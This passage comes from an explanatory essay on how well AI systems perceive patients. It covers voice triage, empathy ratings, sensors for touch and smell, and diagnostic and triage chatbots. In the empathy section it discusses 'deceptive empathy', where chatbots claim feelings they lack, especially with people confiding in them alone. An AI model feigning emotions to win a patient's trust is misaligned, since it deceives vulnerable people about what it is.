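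Three of the four systems could tell the crying from a calm voice when the researchers asked whether the speaker sounded distressed. In the terms of the first section, they detected and identified the sign but failed to act on it. Bartelds and colleagues then instructed the systems to notice how the caller sounded instead of relying on the words alone. The systems mentioned the distress more often but still ended 19 of 20 calls.

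The same instruction worked much better in a bank. Without it, the systems approved 19 of 20 money transfers requested by a caller who sounded frightened. With it, they referred 15 of 20 to staff. The experiment was small and used synthetic voices, although five human listeners all recognised the emotions in them.

A larger test suggests that the best voice systems do act on some kinds of distress. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 systems on 183 scenarios in which the same words call for a different response depending on how they sound. When the four leading systems recognised panic, gasping or grief, they ignored it and followed the caller's words in only 6 per cent of calls. That rose to 52 per cent when they recognised a quieter state, such as confusion, resignation or slurred speech.

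| What the caller says | How it sounds | What the four leading systems did |
|---|---|---|
| "My chest's been a bit tight" | Gasping | All recognised the gasping, and none simply booked an appointment |
| "I'm alright, dear" | Slurred | All recognised the slurring and carried on with a routine check-in |
| A request for an inhaler refill | Breathless | None recognised the breathlessness, and all processed the refill |

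None of the 28 systems passed the breathless caller on to a clinician. The slurred call is also worrying, because slurred speech can be a sign of a stroke. A patient confused by a new medicine, or too dispirited to complain, may sound no more alarming than the slurred caller.

Mangla traced much of the problem to the step between hearing the caller and deciding what to do. One Google model acted correctly 40 per cent of the time in emotional calls when its instructions gave no rule for the situation, and 83 per cent of the time when it had both a rule and a written description of how the caller sounded. However, that description came from the script for the recording. In a separate test, the model's own descriptions often understated the emotion, as when it described a sobbing caller as "stressed and weary".

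About 20 volunteers played the same role as the systems. They followed the words in 26 per cent of the quiet calls they answered, while the leading systems did so in 57 per cent of the same calls. This is only a rough guide to human performance, because the volunteers weren't clinicians and Mangla had told them that the voice was the key to the right answer. The recordings may also have been imperfect, since an AI judge had approved most of them without a human listener. On a sample of 61 clips, the judge agreed with people only a third of the time.

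### Replies that seem caring

Machines look far better when people judge how caring their written replies sound. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies. In 13 of them, raters found the replies of at least one AI system significantly more empathic than those of doctors, nurses or other staff. Both exceptions concerned dermatology.

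Across the 13 studies that the team could combine, the average difference was 0.87 standard deviations in favour of AI. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one is

Φ(0.87 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.73,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Howcroft and colleagues put the difference at roughly two points on a ten-point scale. The results varied enormously between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

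Almost all the raters were judging replies to someone else's request for help. They were patients, clinicians, students or members of the public, who read an exchange and scored it, usually with a single question. Only one study used an established empathy questionnaire, although Howick (2025), a co-author of the review, later wrote in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that the raters had used "validated assessment tools". All the ratings were of written text. Health professionals answered their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. Many of the others used questions posted on public forums, where doctors answer strangers without pay.

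The Chatbot Compassion Quotient, a set of nine scenarios from a University of Cambridge researcher, gave a similar result. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 people recruited online rated replies by ChatGPT, Claude and health professionals for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 and the professionals 2.6. However, some of the scenarios had nothing to do with patients, and the professionals were answering a paid online survey about imaginary people, so they had little reason to put in much effort.

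Longer replies scored higher, and length alone accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation in scores. Similarly, in one of the studies in Howcroft's review, ChatGPT's replies to plastic surgeons' patients scored higher than the staff's, but its short replies did not score significantly higher. Long, considerate replies are easier for a chatbot to write than for a doctor with thirty messages to answer.

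The content of the replies mattered too. Claude's reply to a patient tired of waiting in an emergency department scored highest. It apologised and offered a blanket, water and snacks. The lowest score went to a professional who told a patient that a blood sample had clotted and ended with "Sorry about that." That apology could have been warmer, but Claude's offer would help the patient only if someone brought the items.

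Howick points out that none of the 15 studies measured harm. The studies tested whether a reply sounded empathic, and a kind reply may still miss a warning sign. Howcroft and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the difference affects patients' health, and Qin's (2025) review of health chatbots found few studies that measured effects on health. The ratings are good evidence that AI can write messages that readers find considerate. Howcroft and colleagues suggest having a doctor decide what to tell the patient and using software to improve the wording.

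### The same words under another label

Most raters in these studies didn't know which replies came from a machine, but patients often would know. Howcroft and colleagues cite earlier work on online emotional support in which people rated replies written with AI's help above human ones until they learned how the replies had been written.

In 2024 Moritz Reis and colleagues showed more than 2,000 people the same medical advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor using AI. People found the advice less reliable and less empathic when they thought AI was involved, even alongside a doctor.

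An experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues, also from 2024, avoided the problem of outside raters by asking the recipients themselves how heard they felt. People described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from an AI system or another person, labelled, sometimes falsely, as AI or human. The AI's replies made them feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

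In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine experiments in which more than 6,000 people read AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Again, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. This makes sense if readers take "I'm so sorry you're going through this" as a report of what the writer feels, and doubt that a machine feels anything.

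In the Cambridge study, raters gave high scores even to replies that most of them correctly identified as AI. But they rated the replies before guessing who had written them. People who are told for certain that AI wrote a message could react differently, particularly when it is about their own illness.

### Must empathy be felt?

The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argued in 2022 that AI cannot replace human empathy in health care even in principle. They accept that a machine might become good at recognising emotions, which psychologists call cognitive empathy. They deny that this is enough. Their argument, put briefly, runs:

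1. Empathy in medical care involves being moved by what the patient is going through, as well as recognising it.
2. Being moved directs the clinician's attention to what matters to this patient, and patients who sense that concern are more willing to trust the clinician and talk openly.
3. A machine that detects patterns in faces, voices and words is not moved by anything.
4. Such a machine therefore has no empathy to offer, however well it chooses its words.

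The argument doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is, so more data would not help. It resembles Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows a rulebook to give perfect answers in a language he doesn't understand. Someone could just as successfully follow a rulebook for consoling the bereaved without feeling any sorrow.

People who disagree can reply that patients are helped by what somebody notices and does. A woman whose voice reveals that she can't breathe needs an ambulance, whether or not the person or machine that sends it feels anything. Some definitions of clinical empathy don't mention feeling. *Empathy AI in healthcare* cites one in which empathy consists of understanding the patient's perspective, communicating that understanding and acting on it. The paper also cites research that links sharing patients' emotions to more burnout among professionals, and understanding and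 compassion to less, so feeling every patient's grief may eventually leave a doctor unable to help.

The two sides can agree on the facts and still use the word "empathy" differently. Their more important disagreement is about why a clinician's feelings would matter. According to the second premise, feelings matter because they make clinicians notice more and patients say more, which researchers can test.

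The evidence so far is mixed. The voice systems in Mangla's test often ignored resignation and confusion, which a person moved by the caller might have taken seriously. But adding a written rule and a description of the voice doubled one model's success without giving it any feelings. This narrowed the gap, though the model still did better with other kinds of sound, such as a second voice on the line.

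*Empathy AI in healthcare* cites an earlier finding that counts against the premise, which is that people often disclose more to a machine than to a person because they fear a person's judgement. Someone might find it easier to admit a drinking problem to a program, for example. But people also confide in those they think will care, and a study of the first kind of disclosure can't settle questions about the second.

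Feelings might also matter in themselves. Howick lists things that he thinks no machine can replicate, such as holding a frightened child's hand, reading unspoken distress in a teenager's posture, and sitting in silence with a dying patient. Software with a camera may become able to recognise the teenager's distress, while the child needs a hand to hold. Feeling seems to be part of what the patient wants only in the last case, because a dying patient may want someone who is sorry that he is dying. If so, better sensors or software would not supply that unless machines came to feel.

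A doctor can also comfort a patient while thinking about something else. Someone who cares only about the comfort will see no difference between that doctor and a convincing machine, but anyone who thinks the patient has been deceived will object to both, even though the doctor at least could have felt something.

The risk of deception is greater when a machine claims feelings that nobody has reason to think it has. *Empathy AI in healthcare* lists such "deceptive empathy" among the dangers of using chatbots for therapy, especially when someone confides in a chatbot alone. But a system can respond to feelings without claiming any. For example, it could tell the breathless caller in Mangla's test, "You sound short of breath, so I'm putting you through to a nurse now."

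## Can sensors replace a clinician's touch and smell?

The AI systems in the video and voice studies needed only a phone's camera and microphone, but for touch and smell, engineers have to build the sensor as well as the software that interprets its signals. They have made the most progress with robots that hold an ultrasound probe. Electronic noses do well in small studies but rarely reach clinics, and much of the work on robotic fingers still uses silicone models instead of patients.

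### How fingers and robots feel a lump

A doctor who palpates a patient, which means examining by touch, may notice warmth, fluid, a swollen organ or a lump. Many tumours are stiffer than the tissue around them. Fingertips judge stiffness from how hard they press and how far the tissue gives way, and a robot can do the same with a force sensor and a record of its own position:

stiffness = force ÷ displacement.

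Suppose a probe presses with a force of 2 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple, and sinks in by 8 millimetres. The stiffness at that point is 2 ÷ 0.008 = 250 newtons per metre. If the same force sinks the probe only 4 millimetres a little further along, the stiffness there is 500 newtons per metre, and there may be a lump underneath. The robot can map the stiffness by pressing at many points.

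Fat makes lumps harder to find. Layers of tissue behave roughly like springs stacked on top of each other, with a combined stiffness of

1 ÷ (1/k₁ + 1/k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the stiffnesses of the two layers. If the fat and the tissue below it each have a stiffness of 500, the probe measures 250. A lump ten times as stiff as the tissue it replaces raises the reading to about 455, an increase of 82 per cent. Under twice as much fat, the same lump raises the reading from 167 to 238, or by only 43 per cent. A doctor's fingers have the same difficulty.

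Sensitivity is probably not the main obstacle for robots. *Haptic and Palpation Sensing for Robotic Surgery* reports that touch sensors are usually more sensitive than human skin, and that surgeons differ in the smallest change in stiffness they can feel. Several groups are now making touch sensors small enough to work inside the body. Hori and Konishi (2025), in *Depth-estimation of stiffness singularity in an elastic object via directional touch sensing*, describe a "microfinger" with an artificial muscle and touch sensors, designed to find stiff spots during keyhole procedures. *Bimodal Tactile Tomography with Bayesian Sequential Palpation for Intracavitary Microstructure Profiling* describes ElastoSight, a probe that reaches a tumour through an endoscope (a flexible tube passed into the body), rotates to find the tumour's centre, and then slides to trace its edge.

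A German team compared a sensor with surgeons' hands. In *Proof of concept of a static approach to determine mechanical tissue properties*, six surgeons reached into a cardboard box, felt blocks of soft silicone and drew the shape of the stiffer piece hidden in each. The team's device then scanned a block containing a star-shaped piece. Silicone is much simpler than a patient, however. *3D- and 4D-Printed Nano-Enabled Soft Robots for Cancer Diagnosis and Therapy*, a September 2026 review, warns that artificial tumours may not reproduce a lesion's depth or the variety of tissue around it. It calls the evidence in cancer limited and recommends testing on fresh human tissue and checking the results against a pathologist's report.

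A robot could also let a doctor somewhere else feel what it touches, and the doctor would still interpret it. *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* reports that doctors can judge stiffness more reliably with such feedback even when it doesn't reproduce the exact feel of the tissue, as long as it preserves the difference between harder and softer places.

Palpation also reveals more than stiffness. A doctor pressing on a sore abdomen feels the muscles tighten and sees the patient wince, often before the patient says anything. A robot would have to combine its force readings with camera images and the patient's answers to locate the pain.

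### Robots that hold an ultrasound probe

A machine doesn't need to feel a lump if it can make an image of it. An ultrasound scanner sends sound into the body and builds a picture from the echoes. The picture depends heavily on the skill of the person holding the probe, as Qin, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions*, point out. A robot therefore has to find the right place on the body, hold the probe at the right angle and keep the pressure steady. One robot kept its contact force between 6 and 10 newtons while scanning the spines of four volunteers, none of whom reported pain, according to *What Ranges of Probe Pressure Are Applied During Ultrasound Examinations?*

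*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a July 2026 review of robots in clinical care, lists several that researchers have tested on people. The most independent scans the thyroid, a gland in the neck, by itself while staff watch for safety. Its scans were close in quality to those that clinicians made by hand, and good enough to help find and describe nodules. Other robots let a specialist scan the abdomen of a patient in a distant rural clinic. This saves the patient a journey, but the specialist still does the perceiving. The images were comparable to ordinary ones, though the examinations took longer.

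A robot for screening the abdominal aorta, the body's main artery, falls between the two. It looks for an aneurysm, a dangerous widening that can burst. In *A Robotic Ultrasound System for Automated Abdominal Aorta Screening*, an operator marked the area to scan and approved the range of pressure. The robot then swept the probe across the abdomen, chose the best images and measured the artery. It got usable views from all ten volunteers, and its measurements were generally within the accepted margin of error. But the volunteers were healthy and nine were aged 20 to 30, while aneurysms mostly affect older people. The study shows that the robot can measure a normal aorta, but it couldn't test whether the robot would catch an aneurysm.

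Antolin, Roson and colleagues (2025) also studied healthy volunteers in *Validation of a tele-robotic ultrasound system for abdomen and thyroid gland explorations*. They note that after two decades of promising results, there is still too little evidence about how remote-controlled ultrasound works in routine practice.

### Joy Milne and the smell of Parkinson's disease

Some nurses use smell every day. Zaraska (2026), in *Sniffing out the link between odor and disease*, describes the anthropologist Hanna Marie Ihlebæk's interviews with nurses on a Norwegian cancer ward. One nurse reported recognising a urine infection from the corridor, and another said she could smell bleeding in the gut. These are the nurses' own accounts, so they don't show how often a suspicious smell was a false alarm.

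Researchers have tested Joy Milne's sense of smell much more carefully. Milne, a former nurse, noticed a musky odour on her husband a decade before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease, a brain disease that causes slowness, stiffness and tremor (Williams, *Chemicals on the Skin Could Enable Parkinson’s Detection*). Tilo Kunath of the University of Edinburgh later asked her to smell T-shirts worn by people with and without the disease. *Detection of Volatile Organic Compounds as an emerging strategy for Parkinson’s disease* reports that she made one mistake, saying that someone in the healthy group had Parkinson's. Doctors diagnosed that person with the disease soon afterwards.

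The smell seemed to come from sebum, the oil that skin produces. *Discovery of Volatile Biomarkers of Parkinson's Disease from Sebum* (2019) analyzed sebum wiped from the upper backs of 43 people with Parkinson's and 21 without it. A pattern of airborne compounds distinguished the two groups, and researchers confirmed it in 31 other people.

The laboratory method works very differently from a nose. A machine warms the swab and sends the vapour through a long, narrow tube. Compounds pass through at different speeds, and a mass spectrometer at the far end breaks each one into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Software then searches thousands of measurements for combinations that differ between patients and healthy people.

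Walton-Doyle, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder*, used this method on 46 people with Parkinson's and 28 without. Their program misclassified about one person in five. They also studied nine people with a sleep disorder that makes them act out their dreams and multiplies the odds of later Parkinson's by about 130. The paper calls the person who smelled their samples a "hyperosmic individual", someone with an exceptionally keen sense of smell. Milne is one of the paper's authors.

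The smeller correctly separated three samples from people with Parkinson's from three healthy ones, without being told how many there were of each. Of the nine people with the sleep disorder, the smeller classed three as having Parkinson's. Two of the nine later developed early signs of the disease, and both were among those three. Someone who picked three of the nine at random would include both

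7 ÷ 84 = 1 time in 12.

The result is therefore suggestive, but it could easily be luck. The laboratory program did even better at separating Parkinson's, the sleep disorder and good health, with an error rate of 6 per cent. But it had 613 chemical measurements to choose from and only 34 people, so some of the pattern may not appear in other people. Walton-Doyle and colleagues plan to check it in a larger group.

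Other versions of the test are faster and reportedly more accurate. In *Paper Spray Ionization Ion Mobility Mass Spectrometry of Sebum Classifies Biomarker Classes*, Sarkar, Sinclair and colleagues (2022) analysed swabs from 150 people, taking three minutes for each. *A Nose to Diagnose*, a University of Manchester text republished by Neuroscience News, reports that the swab test is 95 per cent accurate. Even if sensitivity and specificity were both that high, screening 10,000 people, 100 of whom had Parkinson's, would detect 95 cases and produce 495 false positives, so only 16 per cent of positive results would be correct. The test would be much more useful for patients who already have a tremor or a sleep disorder.

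Milne's ability is so rare that it is weak evidence about clinicians in general. Neurologists don't diagnose Parkinson's by smell, so a skin test could be less accurate than Milne and still detect something that almost every doctor misses.

### Electronic noses

A mass spectrometer is too bulky and expensive for most clinics. An electronic nose is smaller and cheaper because it doesn't identify each compound. It contains several sensors, often made of a metal oxide whose electrical resistance changes when gas touches it. Each sensor reacts to a different range of gases, so a breath produces a pattern of responses. Software learns which patterns are more common in people with a disease.

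*eNose technologies in the detection of cancer* (Neugut and Neugut, 2026) pooled 37 studies covering 1,365 people with cancer and 2,249 without. Average sensitivity was 86 per cent and specificity 84 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5. That is close to the 5.7 for emergency doctors' quick impressions of who was seriously ill, though the tasks are too different to say which is better.

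The average hides big differences between studies. The counts below come from the sensitivities, specificities and group sizes in the review.

| Study | Comparison group | Cancers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, Russia, 2020 | Healthy people | 19 of 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Lung cancer, Netherlands, 2014 | People with COPD | 17 of 18 | 7 of 8 |
| Lung cancer, Netherlands, 2023 | People without cancer | 72 of 76 | 61 of 120 |
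| Stomach cancer, Israel, 2019 | People without cancer | 3 of 3 | 153 of 723 |

COPD is a chronic lung disease, common in smokers, that a doctor may need to tell apart from cancer. The Dutch device in the 2014 study flagged nearly everybody, so its high sensitivity meant little. A different device did much better in 2023, finding 14 of 15 lung cancers with no false alarms among 16 people with COPD. Both studies were too small to settle the matter.

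The Israeli stomach study gives the best idea of how the device would perform in screening, because few of the people tested had cancer. The device found all three cases, but only about one alarm in 52 was correct. In 31 of the 37 studies, researchers recruited people with cancer and people without it separately. This can make a test look better than it is, since the two groups may differ in age, diet, medicines or the room in which they gave a sample.

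Performance also tends to fall on new samples. *Electronic-Nose Technology for Lung Cancer Detection* describes a system whose accuracy fell from 93 per cent initially to 79 per cent in validation. *Innovative Approaches to Early Detection of Cancer* cites a review of 52 studies in which specificity ranged from 10 to 100 per cent.

Clinics already use some breath tests. In the one Zaraska describes, for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, the patient drinks a solution containing a heavy form of carbon. If the bacterium is present, it turns the solution into carbon dioxide, and a laboratory finds the heavy carbon in the patient's breath. This test has a single known target that a healthy stomach doesn't produce, but there is no agreed target for cancer. Neugut and Neugut cite a review of 118 studies that linked 458 compounds to cancer, of which only 116 appeared in more than one study.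 For the five most often reported compounds, 30 studies found higher levels in people with cancer and 11 found lower levels.

### A pulse in the colour of a face

Some sensors detect things that no clinician could see, feel or smell. An ordinary camera can measure a pulse from a few feet away. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the skin, and blood absorbs green light strongly, so the face reflects very slightly less green for a moment. Software can find this change in four steps:

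1. Find the face in every frame of the video and select an area such as the forehead and cheeks.
2. Average the green brightness of all the pixels in that area, which gives one number per frame.
3. Work out which frequency is strongest in the rise and fall of those numbers, within the range at which a heart can beat.
4. Multiply that frequency by 60.

If the strongest peak is at 1.2 hertz, the brightness rises and falls 1.2 times a second, and the pulse is

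1.2 × 60 = 72 beats a minute.

Averaging many pixels lets a camera detect the pulse. If the pulse changes a pixel's brightness by 0.2 units on a scale of 255, and random camera noise changes it by 2, the noise hides the pulse in any single pixel. Averaging 10,000 pixels divides independent noise by √10,000, or 100, which reduces it to 0.02 units, a tenth of the pulse signal.

Movement is a harder problem because it affects all the pixels together, so averaging doesn't remove it. If a patient rocks back and forth 1.5 times a second, the light on her face changes at the same rate, and the software may report a pulse of 90. A longer recording gives a more exact frequency. Ten seconds of video can separate pulses about 6 beats a minute apart, and thirty seconds can separate pulses 2 beats apart. But a patient who is struggling to breathe may not be able to keep still that long.

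Darker skin contains more melanin, a pigment that absorbs light on its way to the blood vessels and back. The camera therefore receives a weaker pulse signal with much the same noise. If the signal in the example fell to a quarter of its strength, it would be 2.5 times the noise instead of 10 times, and a small movement could more easily hide it. Brighter light helps, but developers also need to report errors separately for different skin tones, since a device that fails on dark skin could still have a good average if most of the volunteers were pale.

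A nurse can measure a patient's pulse with two fingers on the wrist without any of these problems, and so can a cheap fingertip clip. A camera is most useful when nobody is with the patient, as on a video call.

### Heart function from an electrocardiogram, sex from a retina

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find abnormal rhythms and heart attacks, but they normally need an ultrasound scan to find out how strongly the heart pumps. In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reported that AI could identify a weakly pumping heart from the ECG alone, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 86 per cent. They had trained it on ECGs from tens of thousands of patients, using the same patients' ultrasound scans as the correct answers.

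The Mayo Clinic then tested the software in everyday practice, in a trial of more than 22,000 patients that Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues reported in 2021. Some primary care teams received the AI's results and others didn't. Doctors with the results newly diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1 per cent of patients, compared with 1.6 per cent for the other teams, a modest gain. Few of the devices for touch or smell have been tested in a comparable trial.

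Software can infer a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye, as it can from a chest X-ray, although eye doctors see no obvious difference between men's and women's retinas. Obuchowicz and colleagues add that models can estimate haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, from the same photographs. They caution that such models may rely on quirks of a dataset. For example, if one hospital had treated mostly men and used an older camera, software could appear to recognise male eyes when it was actually detecting the camera.

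### Four causes of the remaining gaps

The gaps that remain have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Several devices suffer from more than one.

| Cause | Clearest example | Is the gap narrowing? |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate sensor | Cancer on the breath | Slowly |
| No labelled data | Feeling for a lump | Little sign of it |
| No proof in ordinary clinics | Parkinson's skin swabs | Yes for ECGs, barely for smell |
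| No machine able to act on what it senses | A full abdominal examination | Only for single, set tasks |

Results from trained dogs suggest that electronic noses are limited by their sensors. In Science News' *Dogs team up with AI to sniff out cancer*, dogs working with AI detected 245 of 261 cancers from breath samples, with 60 false alarms among 1,048 people without cancer. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 16, three times the average for electronic noses. The comparison is rough because the participants and cancers differed, but breath seems to contain more information than current sensors extract. Cheap sensors also drift, meaning their response to the same gas changes over time. Neugut and Neugut found that three teams had reduced drift with better software. They also found that among devices with up to 15 sensors, those with more sensors missed fewer cancers.

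A sensor exists for palpation, but there is very little data because hospitals don't record how hard a doctor pressed on an abdomen or how far it gave way. Researchers would have to collect these recordings and match each one with a scan or biopsy. Somewhat more data exists for smell. The electronic noses in the review were trained on data from an average of only 121 people, but the Manchester team has recruited 500 for its work on skin oil, according to the University of Manchester's *A step closer to diagnosing Parkinson's with a skin-swab test*.

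Nearly all of the smell devices remain unproven in ordinary clinics. Only four of the 37 cancer studies recruited all their participants before anyone knew who had cancer. *Noninvasive SARS-CoV-2 detection using a low-cost electronic nose* (March 2026) reports up to 89 per cent accuracy for COVID-19 but doesn't compare the device with the rapid tests people already use at home. A new device has to be better, cheaper or easier to use than the existing test.

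The inability to act is the least studied of these problems. When a doctor feels something firm in the abdomen, she presses again from another angle, asks the patient to breathe in and perhaps checks the groin. She chooses each movement based on what she has just found. The aorta robot mostly follows a path it plans in advance, and its designers leave closer use of the images to guide the probe for future work. The thyroid robot is more independent, but it examines only one gland. Moravec's paradox still seems to hold here, since movements that are easy for a trained hand are hard for a machine.

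### Structural limits or engineering problems?

Obuchowicz and colleagues describe tasks that need physical examination and the combining of several senses as "fundamentally human-dependent". A structural limit should remain however good the sensors, data and robots become, and none of the four causes above is structural in that sense. The ECG software overcame a shortage of labelled data by using scans that patients had already had, and the thyroid robot senses and moves without a human hand on the probe. These successes are narrow, but they are hard to explain if machines are in principle incapable of this kind of perception.

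The Polish team also lists legal responsibility as an obstacle, and its case there is stronger. Better sensors wouldn't settle who is liable when a robot injures someone. That is a reason to keep a doctor in charge, but it doesn't affect whether the robot can find a lump.

Some natural limits apply to doctors as much as to machines. A tumour as soft as the tissue around it can't be found by its stiffness, and a disease that releases no distinctive compounds can't be detected by smell.

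An engineering problem can still take a long time to solve. British researchers showed in 2004 that dogs could pick out the urine of people with bladder cancer more often than chance, and 22 years later Neugut and Neugut still want more research before electronic noses enter clinics. Zaraska writes that sniffing tests now appear within reach because of better instruments and machine learning, but the slow progress so far is a reason for caution about when they will arrive. The Polish team could be right for the next five to ten years that machines won't replace a doctor's hands, even if its explanation is wrong.

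Machines can also get the same information without copying a sense. A blood test finds the ketones that give some diabetic patients fruity breath, and an ultrasound scan can show fluid in a knee when two doctors disagree about whether it is there. But someone has to decide to run these tests, whereas the Norwegian nurse smelled an infection from the corridor without being prompted to check for one. To match her, a hospital would need sensors that monitor every patient continuously, with few enough false alarms that staff keep responding.

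## How much of medical care can be automated with limited perception?

Many medical decisions don't require anyone to smell, touch or even see the patient. A doctor renewing a prescription for blood pressure pills may look only at recent readings and a blood test. A machine with limited perception could do the same work if the information is in the record, or if the patient or somebody nearby can supply it. Machines have done best in cases where a clinician had already supplied the information.

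### Diagnosing from the case file

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that guides a language model through a diagnosis step by step. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to the news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). General physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and the internet, and 22 per cent without them. On American emergency admissions, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the tests MAI-DxO ordered also cost less than the doctors' did.

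박 reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals would normally give cases this hard to specialists or a team. MAI-DxO has therefore outperformed generalists working outside their usual role, which is easier than outperforming a hospital.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The doctor or machine starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the file doesn't contain the answer, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against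 the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and a fifth checks for mistakes.

One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and "peritonsillar swelling and bleeding". Someone had already examined her throat, recognised that the swelling was beside the tonsils, and thought it worth recording. If MAI-DxO asks about her abdomen, the Gatekeeper replies in clinical language with what a doctor felt there. MAI-DxO never has to recognise a sign itself or allow for an examiner having missed one, even though doctors can disagree about something as simple as fluid in a knee.

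The test's price list shows this division of labour. A physician visit costs $300 and covers both questions and examination findings, so a doctor is assumed to be in the room. The doctors competing against MAI-DxO also had to work through the Gatekeeper, which removed any advantage they might have gained from seeing the patient. The results are strong evidence that a machine can decide what to look for and interpret what a clinician finds.

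An earlier *Science* paper used real emergency records from Boston but has the same limitation, because emergency staff had seen the patients and written the notes that the model read. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers graded an OpenAI model at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

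### AMIE in a Boston clinic

A machine that questions patients directly has less help. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a text-chat version of AMIE on 100 adults with urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE asked each patient about their problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with a clinician. The researchers sent the clinician the transcript and a summary before the appointment, which took place up to five days after the chat.

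Patient safety in this study depended heavily on people. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those seeking help for mental health problems. A doctor supervised every chat live, ready to stop it, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. No chat had to be stopped, but supervisors commented in three cases. In one, the supervisor clarified the patient's symptoms to rule out a possible emergency.

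A record of no stops in 100 chats is encouraging but can't rule out a fairly high risk. If 3 per cent of chats were dangerous enough to stop, a run of 100 without any would still occur about one time in 20:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 cases (56 per cent). The diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases and among its full list of up to seven in 88. A list of seven that contains the right answer is useful to a clinician who can examine the patient and order tests, but much less useful to a patient alone at home.

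Doctors who didn't know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' lists, but found the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment more practical and cost-effective. The comparison wasn't independent, because many of the clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions before seeing the patient. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have been judged against an opinion it had influenced. In the other 46, its accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

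### Checking notes in Nairobi

A much larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, questioned the patients, did all the examining and typed the notes. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, read the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinical officer had to acknowledge a red warning but could reject the advice.

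Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Since the 16 per cent reduction amounted to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, clinicians with the tool must still have made a diagnostic error in nearly three visits out of ten.

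When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8 per cent of those treated with the tool's help said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The physicians' ratings may overstate the benefit, because a clinician who writes fuller notes can score better without examining anyone more carefully. The raters couldn't know about a wheeze that the clinician hadn't heard. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

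AI Consult couldn't see or touch patients, but it could make clinicians more thorough by catching some skipped checks. Penda set it to give a red warning if a patient's vital signs were missing, so it could prompt a clinician to take a feverish child's temperature.

### Missed emergencies

Consumer chatbots have no clinician to examine the patient or check the advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it that month on triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. The study used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings. Each version had 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's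 race and sex, for 960 answers in all.

The chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 emergencies (52 per cent). All 64 came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous state of uncontrolled diabetes that can make the breath smell fruity. A further test used four emergencies with more obvious signs.

| Emergency | Under-triaged with symptoms and history only | Under-triaged with measurements added |
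|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

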